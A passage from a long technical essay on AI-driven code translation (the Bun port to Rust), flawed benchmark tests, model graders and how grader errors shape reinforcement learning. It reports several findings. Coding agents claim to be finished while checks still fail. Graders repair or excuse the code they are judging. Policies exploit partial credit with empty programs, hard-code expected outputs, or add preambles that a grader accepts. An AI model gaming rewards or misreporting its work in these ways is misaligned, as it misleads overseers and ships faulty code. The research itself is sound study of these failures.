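Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), and the team has since fixed them all. That is about one for every 41,000 lines of new code, which is impressive for 11 days' work, but the count leaves out any regressions that users haven't run into yet. Most of the known regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different in each.

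In Zig, for example, an assertion is an ordinary function, so the code inside its parentheses always runs. Sumner's port used a Rust assertion that the compiler removes, along with the code inside it, from the release builds that users receive. One of these assertions contained a call that registers a file for hot reloading, a feature that updates a page while a developer edits it. Hot reloading therefore worked in debug builds but broke for some projects in release builds. In another case, the Zig code ignored a stray last byte when it read text stored in two-byte units, but the Rust function that replaced it shut the program down.

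In a third regression, the port set the block size in a table of filenames to 64 instead of the original's 2,048, with a comment explaining that 64 was a placeholder until a later phase. This reduced the table's capacity from 8.4 million long filenames to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Any test that stayed under that limit would have passed, however often it ran, but an engineer who read the comment might have asked whether the later phase had happened. Reading the code works less well for the assertion, which looks right to anyone who doesn't know how the two languages differ.

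Another problem was memory safety, the main reason for the port. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", which exempts them from some of the compiler's checks, so programmers must make sure themselves that ordinary code can't cause memory errors by calling them. About 4% of the new code is in these blocks. By 16 May, two days after the merge, a public bug report had shown that one of them broke this rule. As Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes it, the report's author created a path from some bytes, freed the bytes, and then asked for the path's contents. The program returned a reference to the freed memory, even though the calling code contained nothing marked unsafe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) notes that the fault appears only when the code is used in particular ways, and that the proposed fix was to mark the function that creates the path as unsafe too.

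The bug report relied on Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for forbidden operations. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can only find faults in the runs it observes and cannot establish that code is safe for every possible caller. To establish that, someone has to reason about each unsafe block and everything that might call it. Sumner expects the share of unsafe code to shrink, but Bun will always need some because it relies on libraries written in C and C++.

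Bun was also an unusually favourable case. The engineering newsletter *The Pulse* concludes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a port needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Many old codebases that people want to translate have neither.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

A suite can also contain tests that use the wrong standard of correctness. The best evidence comes from two benchmarks that turn real changes to open-source projects into tasks. A model reads a description of a bug or feature and edits the code, which must then pass tests based on the human programmer's original change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve any of these 138 consistently in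 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious problems in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One task is to add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original change fixed three, and the tests check all three.

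The audit looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that pass wrong work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers both kinds of mistake in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

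The reviewers disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. Engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' review for only 4.1%. Lenient tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, which fail good solutions, because a pass on a lenient test looks like any other. Even the engineers may therefore have missed some. The best models' pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete work, and others may come from models that guessed or remembered what the tests required.

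Grading a translation avoids some of these problems if the tests use only the program's outer interface, as Bun's do. Tests that call internal functions by name would reject a good translation that organises the code differently.

### Training on short programs

The published training experiments avoid most of the difficulties of a port like Bun's by using short, self-contained programs. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) built one grader that works for any programming language. Each problem requires a program to read some text and print one particular answer. The grader compiles the program if necessary, runs it on example inputs and compares its output with the expected text. The only language-specific part is a few lines of settings for installing the language and running a program in it.

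They trained a separate copy of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, for each of five less common languages, using GRPO on 5,369 competitive programming problems with 32 attempts per problem. The scores below are percentages of new problems solved on the first attempt.

| Language | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lua | 11 | 23 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 |
| R | 10 | 15 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 |
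| Fortran | 0 | 15 |

The untrained model solved only 0.09% of the Fortran training problems, yet these rare successes were enough for it to start learning. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate Fortran solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that scored 12% on the same test. The copy scored only 3%. Because of front-loading, a grader that only compared text was more useful here than examples from a stronger model.

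The reward had to be all or nothing. When the team tried giving partial credit to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong answer, or that passed only the tests the policy could see, models were very likely to exploit it with empty programs or memorised answers. This rules out simple partial credit as a way to get more information from a test suite. An all-or-nothing grader would give a long translation with thousands of correct details and one mistake the same reward as an empty program.

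In *Agnostics*, the model writes programs to match a description rather than translating them. Wu and colleagues train on translation itself, with a method they call OORL. They collected 2,400 problems in which the policy, Qwen3-8B, translates a short Python or C++ program into one of six languages. The reward is 1 if the translation is in the right format, compiles and passes the unit tests, and 0 otherwise.

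This reward does not identify which part of a failed translation was wrong. To add some of that information, Wu and colleagues use a compiler to generate programs known to be equivalent. Compiling the same C code with different optimisation settings produces different lower-level versions that should all do the same thing. The researchers then alter these to make versions that do something else. This gets around Rice's theorem because they never have to decide whether two given programs are equivalent. The method depends on the compiler being correct, and it supplies equivalent programs only in forms the compiler can produce.

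A second part of the training uses 9,600 groups of these versions. Each version's score is a constant β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes that version than the original model did. The policy then minimises

loss = −log σ(mean score of equivalent versions − mean score of altered versions) + λ × variance of the equivalent versions' scores

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term pushes the equivalent versions above the altered ones. The second, with λ set to 1, discourages the policy from preferring one equivalent version to another.

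Wu and colleagues report that the model's score on a test of translation between 11 languages rose from 50.96% to 58.46% with unit-test rewards alone, and to 63.15% with the extra term. Replacing that term with an ordinary comparison of good and bad pairs gave only 58.70%, which suggests that the treatment of equivalence mattered more than the additional data. The policy also improved at translating into languages it hadn't practised as targets. For example, its score for Python to Go rose from 37.25% to 59.32%.

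These scores come from tests similar to the training reward. They are good evidence that the policy learned to write short translations that pass tests, but they don't measure whether anyone could maintain the translated code, or whether the same reward would work for half a million lines.

### Migration as a test of coding agents

For larger codebases, the evidence comes from benchmarks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) includes 13 migration tasks, each of which moves an old open-source project through successive releases of the software it is built on. One takes a web application from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to version 8.1. This is a narrower change than translating the code into a new language, but in both cases the main requirement is that the program keeps behaving as it did.

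The grader is a form of differential testing. It replays hidden recordings of the original program's behaviour, adjusted where the instructions document a change. It also checks that the code uses the new release and no longer relies on outdated features. An agent passes a step only if every check succeeds, and solves a task only if it passes every step. Each step starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one.

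Nine models made four attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol tied for the best result on migration, each succeeding in 10 of 52 attempts (19.2%), and the average over all nine models was 13.9%. One fault in a long chain of steps is enough to fail an attempt, so the code in a failed attempt may still be mostly correct. Across all 69 tasks in the benchmark, which include other kinds of engineering, Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but solved 18.5% of tasks.

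The agents often graded their own work poorly. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. Agents rarely ran short of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and an agent that has misread a requirement will write tests with the same misreading.

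Successful attempts more often compared the program with something independent. In one migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded the Guice library without being asked to, which changed how the application handled two web requests, and the attempt failed. In a successful attempt at the same task, the agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and restored the old version.

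## How well do current models grade large programs?

The coding agents in *Multi-step SWE* often misjudged their own work. *The Verification Horizon* tests whether a separate model can do better on whole programs. A model grader receives a specification and the repository (all the project's files) that another model wrote from it, then scores the repository. The best grader picked the best of up to four attempts about 70% of the time. The code it rated good enough failed more than a third of the hidden tests on average.

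The tasks come from *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from 104 open-source Python libraries. A coding agent starts with an empty folder and a specification of about 18,800 tokens, and has to write the whole library. The benchmark measures how much of it works by running the original project's tests, which the agent never sees. The original libraries have between 300 and 120,000 lines of code, but only 32 have 4,000 or more. Most are far smaller than Bun, so the results provide little direct evidence about programs of half a million lines.

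The Qwen Team collected attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and kept up to four per task, choosing attempts whose test results differed widely. These are easier to rank than four attempts of nearly the same quality, which a policy often produces when it tries the same problem several times. The grader turned the specification into a checklist, checked the code against each item and gave an overall score, where 8 or more meant passing quality.

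### Measuring agreement with the tests

Suppose four attempts at one library pass 80%, 60%, 50% and 20% of the hidden tests, and the grader scores them 7, 8, 5 and 3. The study would use three measures to compare the scores with the tests:

- Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks on which the grader's top choice is also the best attempt by the tests. Here the grader chose the 60% attempt, so this task counts as a miss. Guessing among four attempts would be right 25% of the time.
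- Regret is how much worse the chosen attempt is than the best one, here 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.
- Kendall's tau looks at every pair of attempts, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order from those in the right order, and divides by the number of pairs. The grader has five of the six pairs right, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Perfect order gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.

The study also measures how well a grader works as a filter by averaging the test results of all attempts it scored 8 or higher. The table gives results for four graders given the same instructions. The last two columns describe the attempts that passed the filter.

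| Grader | Best-of-N accuracy (%) | Regret | Kendall's tau | Share of tests passed | Attempts kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4 | 0.052 | 0.579 | 0.615 | 139 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3 | 0.054 | 0.553 | 0.595 | 129 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6 | 0.080 | 0.493 | 0.610 | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5 | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0.611 | 118 |

All four graders did much better than guessing. Assuming no ties, Opus's tau of 0.579 means it ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 71% for DeepSeek. When Opus chose the wrong attempt, its choice passed on average about 18 percentage points fewer tests than the best one (0.052 ÷ 0.296), so its mistakes were not all near-ties.

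The differences between graders ranked next to each other are less certain. With about 100 tasks, each accuracy figure has a standard error of four or five points from chance alone. Qwen 3.7 Plus also varied by about ten points between runs, while Opus varied least of the four. The gap between Opus and DeepSeek is probably real, but the three points between Opus and Qwen 3.7 Plus could easily be noise. Some candidates came from earlier or related versions of the graders, and the paper doesn't report whether graders favoured them.

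### A better ranker isn't always a better filter

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 13 points lower than Qwen 3.7 Plus at choosing the best attempt, but the code it accepted did slightly better on the hidden tests (0.611 against 0.595). The Qwen Team concludes that ranking ability does not guarantee filtering quality. The difference in test scores is too small to show that DeepSeek is the better filter, since each average covers fewer than 140 attempts, and at a threshold of 9 Qwen did slightly better (0.683 against 0.671). Even so, Qwen's lead in choosing the best attempt gave it no visible advantage in filtering.

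One possible reason is that the ranking measures compare attempts at the same library, while the filter pools attempts from all libraries. A grader that gives high scores mostly to attempts at easy libraries would pass code that does well on tests, even if it couldn't tell which of four attempts at a particular library was best.

Which ability matters depends on how a developer uses the grades. If there are many attempts to choose from, the grader can reject good ones as long as it accepts few bad ones. If there are only a few attempts per task, it must also accept enough good ones to train on. In reinforcement learning, every score affects the policy and equal scores provide no training signal, so the grader needs to rank attempts correctly and give them different scores.

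A stricter threshold selects better attempts but leaves fewer of them. Opus scored only 30 attempts at 10 or higher, and on average these passed 72.1% of the tests, still failing more than a quarter.

The graders also judged code from models that newer ones have surpassed. The best agents passed about 40% of the tests when *NL2Repo-Bench* appeared, and *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports 75.3% for Claude Opus 5. Newer code may be harder for the graders to judge. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that models reading code changes without running them accepted more failed changes as the coding agents improved.

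### How the graders went wrong

The grader's first instructions were to write a checklist, review the code against it and report a score. Graders often read the code without testing it. When they did write tests, these were too few or too simple to expose real faults, so code that looked plausible passed. The Qwen Team changed the instructions repeatedly to deal with this and the problems that followed, using Qwen-Plus as the grader throughout.

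| Version | Problem the change addressed | Best-of-N accuracy (%) | Regret | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| v1 | Reading the code without running it | 57.9 | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| v2 | Testing functions but never the whole program | 63.9 | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| v3 | Repairing or excusing the code | 62.4 | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| v4 | Reading too much of the code | 67.4 | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| v5 | Remaining lapses, with longer rules and lists of banned commands | 59.6 | 0.098 | 0.471 |

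Even after the grader began running tests, it tended to test one function at a time. A library's functions can all work separately while the library itself fails on import, for example because two modules use the same name or need incompatible versions of another package. Version 2 therefore called for a test of the whole program.

The next problem was that the grader stopped acting as a grader. It sometimes fixed a bug before evaluating the code, so its tests missed the bug. It also ran tests that the assessed model had left in the repository instead of writing its own. When a test failed, it sometimes judged the program's different behaviour to be acceptable. That judgment can be correct, as it was for the Bun parser that read a document it was supposed to reject, so a grader needs to distinguish reasonable differences from real faults.

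Version 4 addressed graders that read large parts of the repository when they needed only the entry points and interface descriptions. The extra text filled the model's context window and drew attention away from the relevant code. Version 5 added more rules, and most scores fell. The paper's explanation is that a model can follow only so many detailed instructions at once, so the right amount of detail depends on the grader.

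The steady rise in tau from version 1 to version 4 is good evidence that the instructions helped. The published gain excludes any improvement from telling the grader to run code, because the table starts after that change. The 9.5-point improvement in accuracy is less certain. The team chose version 4 because it did best on these 104 tasks, so its score probably includes some luck. Qwen 3.6 Plus, apparently the same grader with the same instructions, scores 62.6% rather than 67.4% in the paper's later comparison of models. Regret hardly changed, because with version 4 the grader chose the best attempt more often than with version 1, but its wrong choices were worse.

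The evidence that version 5 was worse is also mixed, because accuracy fell by nearly eight points while tau stayed almost the same. More rules clearly didn't help, but how much harm they did is less clear. The team developed all five versions with one Qwen model, so other graders might have done better with instructions written for them.

The team used the overall score for these comparisons because it thought the score tracked the hidden tests much better than the share of checklist items passed did. With the first three versions, however, the checklist share correlated better with the tests. In the later comparison, the overall score had the higher correlation for all four graders, but only by about 0.01 to 0.05, so a plain checklist captured most of what the graders could detect.

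### Training on code that the grader passed

The Qwen Team then used a grader to choose training data. A strong in-house model wrote complete repositories from specifications, and simple rules removed empty, malformed or timed-out attempts, leaving 19,050. The same model graded these and gave about half of them a score of 8 or more. The team then trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, to imitate the selected attempts. This method, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, differs from RLVR in that the smaller model's own attempts are not graded.

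The table gives scores on the benchmark after different amounts of training. Qwen 3.6 Turbo scored 11.41 before training. The two smaller datasets ran out at step 426, so the last score for each is in the 450 column.

| Training data | Attempts | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Passed by the grader | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
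| Everything | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

Training on data that the grader had passed gave a final score 1.91 points higher than training on a random sample of the same size, which is consistent with the grader's judgements containing useful information. But most of the improvement came simply from training on the strong model's attempts, since the random sample added 10.2 points.

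The evidence for the grader's contribution is also weak. The model trained on all the data scored 23.14, 21.15 and 24.75 at successive checkpoints. Those changes are larger than the 1.91-point gap between the filtered data and the random sample. Each score averages three evaluation runs, which reduces noise from evaluation but not from training. Several training runs on each dataset would show whether the advantage is reliable.

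The highest score came from using all the data, including the half that the grader would have rejected, but this required longer training. An attempt that fails many tests can still contain hundreds of correct lines to imitate. At about 430 to 450 training steps, the filtered data gave a higher score, so the grader may be most useful when computing time is limited.

Since the team tried only one grader, the experiment can't show how much a more capable one would add. The same model wrote and graded the attempts, so it may have overlooked errors caused by its own misunderstandings.

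When a library comes with good tests, a developer can filter attempts without a model grader. *From Repositories to Training Environments* does this with specifications written from real projects. A large Qwen model attempted each project five times, the projects' tests scored the attempts, and the researchers kept 10,947 of the better ones. Training on them raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 23.8 to 46.4 on the same benchmark. The gain is twice the one above, but the paper used a different model, projects and agent software. It also didn't compare the result with training on unfiltered attempts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from filtering with the tests.

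### Graders that only read

Running a large program takes time and a working copy of everything it depends on. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that grades coding agents without running any code. The model reads the record of an agent's attempt to fix a problem in an existing project, including the commands the agent ran and their results, and predicts whether the final change is correct.

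The model answers YES or NO, and its score is

score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the reward model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. Its training labels came from running the projects' tests on earlier attempts, so it learned to predict test results, including any mistakes in them.

The grader also had to read very long records of attempts. Only 12.5% of the attempts fit within a limit of 32,000 tokens, while 99.5% fit within 128,000. The final version reads up to 256,000. When it chose among 32 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, the share of problems solved rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for one coding model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one.

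*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) tested the same grader on two newer models, with eight attempts per problem, and found much smaller gains. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the attempts the grader chose solved 61.6% of problems, compared with 58.6% for random choice and 76.2% for perfect choice. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 67.6%, 64.5% and 78.6%. In both cases the grader captured about a fifth of the possible improvement over random choice. Fewer attempts and different agent software could explain part of the change, and the paper was promoting a rival method, but the results still suggest that the original gains don't carry over well to newer models.

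Shum and colleagues also found that a reward model's success at choosing the best attempt did not predict its success in reinforcement learning. Two early versions of their reward model improved the choice among attempts by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but the policy trained with one version improved smoothly while the policy trained with the other collapsed.

The two graders differed in how well they judged the rest of the attempts. The better one scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the other. Its scores were also better calibrated, meaning they were closer to the true chance of success. If a grader scores many attempts at 0.9 and only 60% of them are correct, the policy gets far too much reward for the failures. Choosing the best attempt hides this problem, because the scores of the other 31 don't matter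 as long as the top one is correct.

In the main training experiment, the researchers added the final reward model's score to the test result. An attempt that passed the tests got 1 plus the score, one that failed got the score alone, and an unfinished one got the score minus 0.5. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, it could separate two failed attempts but couldn't rank a failed attempt above one that passed. With this combined reward, the policy reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. The difference is only 15 problems, but the combination also came first on all four other benchmarks in the paper. With the reward model alone, the policy learned quickly at first and then fell behind. Grading by reading the code seems to have helped when combined with tests, but to have worked less well as a replacement for them.

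### Mistakes in the tests

All these results use a project's tests as the ground truth. The Qwen Team calls the tests only an approximate standard, and argues that a fixed test suite can't anticipate the unusual cases that each new implementation creates. That was a reason for using a model grader. If the grader lowered a program's score because it found a real fault that the tests missed, the study would count the lower score as a grading error.

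The share of tests passed is also a crude measure of quality. A wrong module name that a programmer could fix in a minute can cause hundreds of tests to fail, while a serious fault may cause only one failure. *NL2Repo-Bench* reduces the risk of unfair failures with specifications that describe every function the tests use. An engineer also examined the failures of early attempts and corrected the specification where it was at fault. The resulting specifications make the tests fairer than many others and give the grader an unusually complete description of what the program should do.

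*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when tests and a capable grader disagree, the tests are usually at fault. Its grader, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed and ran work on existing projects. People examined 371 cases where the model disagreed with an automatic test script, and sided with the model in 98.6% of them. The scripts had rejected valid solutions, broken down, or passed superficial fixes. Most of the cases involved setting up software or writing tests, but people also sided with the model in 94.6% of the 93 disagreements about code changes.

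This grader had the advantage of comparing each change with the project's official fix. Without that fix, the scores it gave from reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points. It also judged changes to existing projects, which are usually much smaller than a whole library. Its high agreement with people therefore doesn't mean that the graders of whole repositories were usually right when they disagreed with the tests, though the tests were probably wrong in some of those cases.

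A model can also check the tests before training starts. The Qwen Team built a grader that explores a project and decides whether the task description is clear and whether the tests match it. One description asked for a program to start even when an optional package was missing, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations, so a policy could pass without fixing anything. Another description said only "do-while loop".

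The team compared this grader's judgements with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of tasks it marked as matching that did match) and recall (the share of matching tasks it found). F1 was above 90 for judging whether the description was clear, but only 75 to 81 for judging whether the tests matched the task. The best version had a precision of about 76%, so roughly one in four of the test suites it approved did not match the task, judging by the human labels.

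Giving this grader more information improved its score more than changing the model did. With three votes per task, Qwen-Max scored 75.0 and Qwen-Plus 76.3. Adding worked examples raised Qwen-Max's score to 78.7, and including the official fix as well raised it to 81.2. The labelled set was small, so the exact differences are uncertain.

When the team used the grader to remove doubtful tasks from reinforcement learning, the policy did better on two coding benchmarks and about the same on a third. The grader had also marked as faulty far more of the tasks that a policy never solved than of those it solved often. Developers may therefore mistake a broken task for a hard one and use many attempts on a problem whose tests would reject a correct answer.

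## How do a grader's mistakes change what the model learns?

Two graders with the same error rate can affect training very differently. If a grader's mistakes are random, the policy still gets the right signal, but a weaker one, and learns more slowly. If the grader tends to accept a particular kind of wrong output, the policy can learn to produce more of that kind, which raises its reward.

### Errors that strike all outputs alike

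Suppose a grader passes every correct output with one fixed probability and every wrong output with another, whatever the output looks like. Then

expected reward = f + (t − f) × c

where c is the chance that the policy's output is correct, t is the true-acceptance rate (the share of correct outputs that pass) and f is the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that pass).

If a grader accepts correct answers at a rate of t = 0.9 and wrong answers at a rate of f = 0.3, a policy that is right 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, and one that is right half the time gets 0.60. Correctness rises by 0.30 between the two, but the reward rises by only 0.18, or 0.6 times as much. The reward still goes up whenever correctness does, so on average training pushes the policy in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader.

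GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 0.3 that every output can expect regardless of quality. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in RLVR, explains that this leaves the signal multiplied by t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the exact loss of signal depends on how often the policy is right. In a large group with 20% correct outputs, the average advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by 2.5 with a perfect grader and by about 1.2 with this one.

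A weaker signal means that estimating the direction of the update takes more attempts. By a rough calculation, if the policy is right half the time, an equally good estimate would take about 2.7 times as many attempts with this grader as with a perfect one.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) mathematically models how grader errors affect a whole training run. In the model, the outcome depends on t − f, the rate at which the grader passes right outputs minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. When t − f is above zero, wrong outputs die out, and random errors mainly change how long learning takes. At exactly zero, wrong outputs have no tendency to become more or less common, and below zero they take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial grader errors also found the turning point at zero.

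*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measures how much noise training can tolerate when unit tests supply the reward. When the false rejection and false acceptance rates were both 5%, the policy's best average test score was 0.892. The score fell to 0.869 when both rates were 30%, 0.851 at 40%, and 0.781 at 50%.

At a 50% error rate, the grader is a coin toss, so the policy cannot have learned anything about correctness from its verdicts. The 0.781 score may reflect what the policy could do before training, a separate penalty for bad formatting that stayed in place, or the luck of picking the best of many evaluations. The gap between 0.781 and 0.892 is a better measure of what the grades contributed, and training with the 30%-error grader preserved about four-fifths of it. Nearly every setting had only one training run, so small differences mean little. For example, one of the noisier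 settings, with 5% false rejections and 15% false acceptances, scored 0.906. The paper also warns that its results can't settle whether false rejections or false acceptances do more harm. Swapping the two rates changes the grader's overall accuracy unless exactly half the outputs are correct.

### Correcting for random errors

If developers know a grader's error rates, they can try to undo their effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. The backward correction replaces each grade with

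corrected reward = (grade − f) ÷ (t − f)

With the rates above, the corrected reward for a pass is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and for a fail it is −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. A correct output passes 90% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A wrong output's averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. These averages match the rewards of a perfect grader. With a poor grader, though, the individual rewards become extreme. If t is 0.5 and f is 0.4, a pass earns 6 and a fail earns −4, and a small mistake in the estimated rates changes them a lot.

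The forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate, which is 0.1 here. It gives each passed output a weight of 0.1 in the update and each failed output a weight of −0.9. The weights average zero for correct outputs (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9) and −0.6 for wrong ones. The policy therefore learns by making wrong outputs less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

Neither formula would have any effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages whether a pass and a fail count as 1 and 0 or as 1.17 and −0.5. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this standardisation and use the corrected numbers directly.

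They tested the forward correction on a rule-based grader's real mistakes. A small model grader rechecked a random sample of the answers the rules had rejected, a process they call an appeal. In runs with the smallest Qwen model, the model grader overturned about a quarter of the rejections it rechecked. The reversals restored some lost rewards and gave a running estimate of the false-rejection rate. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

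| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Model grader | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules and appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rules, appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The corrected runs beat plain rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without the correction did worse than plain rules for three of the four policies, perhaps because some of the reversals were mistakes. The model grader gave the worst results and left Llama below its starting point. On 500 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model grader misgraded about half, passing 168 wrong answers and failing 81 right ones. The rules failed 52 right answers and passed no wrong ones.

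It is less clear that the correction helps by undoing the grader's errors. Random errors shrink the expected update but don't change its direction, so there is no wrong direction to correct. The forward weights are the original grades minus 0.9, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged under ideal conditions. The gain presumably comes from some difference between real training and those conditions. One candidate is standardisation, which the uncorrected runs use and the corrected runs skip. A run that skipped standardisation but kept the original grades would help separate the effect of skipping it from the effect of the correction.

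Another of their results counts against the idea that random errors only slow learning down. They trained Llama with 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, so t − f was 0.7, well above zero. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9, whereas training with clean rewards left it at 73.9. The theory describes average updates, but a real run takes large steps based on a few samples, so noisy rewards can apparently do damage that the theory doesn't predict.

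### Same error rate, different mistakes

Real graders don't make mistakes at random. To imitate this, Cai and colleagues set the false-rejection rate at 5% for answers in the usual format and 45% for riskier formats such as decimals. The false-acceptance rate was 20% for both. A fixed rule decided each mistake from the text of the problem and the answer, so the same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict. The index is positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), yet uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3 to 17.6, while the corrected runs reached 31.2 and 31.9. The corrections assume constant error rates, so they can't have undone the dependence on format. This is another reason to suspect that part of their benefit comes from something else.

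Training can also change f, because f is an average over the wrong outputs that the policy currently writes. Suppose that 30 in every 100 wrong answers open with a confident preamble, and that the grader passes exactly those. Then f is 0.3, as before, but the policy can earn more reward by using the preamble more often, without getting more answers right. When 80 in 100 wrong answers have it, f is 0.8 and t − f has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. Past 90 in 100, the grader passes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Something similar may have happened with the small model grader that agreed with people on 82.74% of hard cases but left the policy trained with it worse than before training.

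Cai and colleagues give a formula for the bias that such mistakes add to the update. The bias is the covariance, among equally correct outputs, between the grader's verdict and the change in the weights that would make each output more likely. This covariance is zero if the grader's mistakes are unrelated to anything the policy can change, but not if the grader is more likely to accept wrong answers that have a preamble, because the policy can learn to add one.

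Models don't always exploit a grader's systematic weaknesses, at least in short runs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with a weak test suite whose mistakes occurred naturally. The share of false acceptances drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. This is roughly what *Rate or Fate?* predicts for a suite that is too lenient but still rewards correct programs more than incorrect ones on average. However, close to half of the reward that the suite gave in error went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an auditor could have identified in advance.

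### When accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues work out when training makes accepted errors more common. They leave out false rejections, so every output is either correct, accepted-wrong or rejected. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong:

q = P(accepted-wrong) ÷ [P(correct) + P(accepted-wrong)]

The average reward depends only on the total share of outputs that are either correct or wrong but accepted by the grader. A policy whose outputs are 50% correct and 10% accepted-wrong earns 0.6, and so does one whose outputs are 10% correct and 50% accepted-wrong. Training raises this total, but the reward is the same for a correct output as for a wrong one the grader accepts.

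The theory assumes that the weights move continuously in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. For each group of outputs, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the change in the weights that makes the group more likely most quickly. The subscripts C, A and R stand for correct, accepted-wrong and rejected. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_A − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q × |s_A − s_C|² > 0

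The first term, which Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage, is a dot product, so it is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other. It measures whether changes that make correct outputs more likely relative to rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely relative to correct outputs. For example, a policy might write functions that a grader checks with three tests. If correct functions differ from rejected ones mainly in how closely they match the three expected results, a function that hard-codes those results matches even better, and leakage is positive. Leakage is negative if the difference is mainly in careful handling of the general case, and training then discourages the shortcut.

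The second term is hack bias. Accepted errors influence the direction of the update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs. This term is never negative, and it grows with q if the three gradients stay the same, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors.

The chance of a correct output is p(1 − q), where p is the share of all outputs that the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are hacked. This chance can keep rising while q grows, as long as p grows fast enough to make up for it.

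### A case with three outputs

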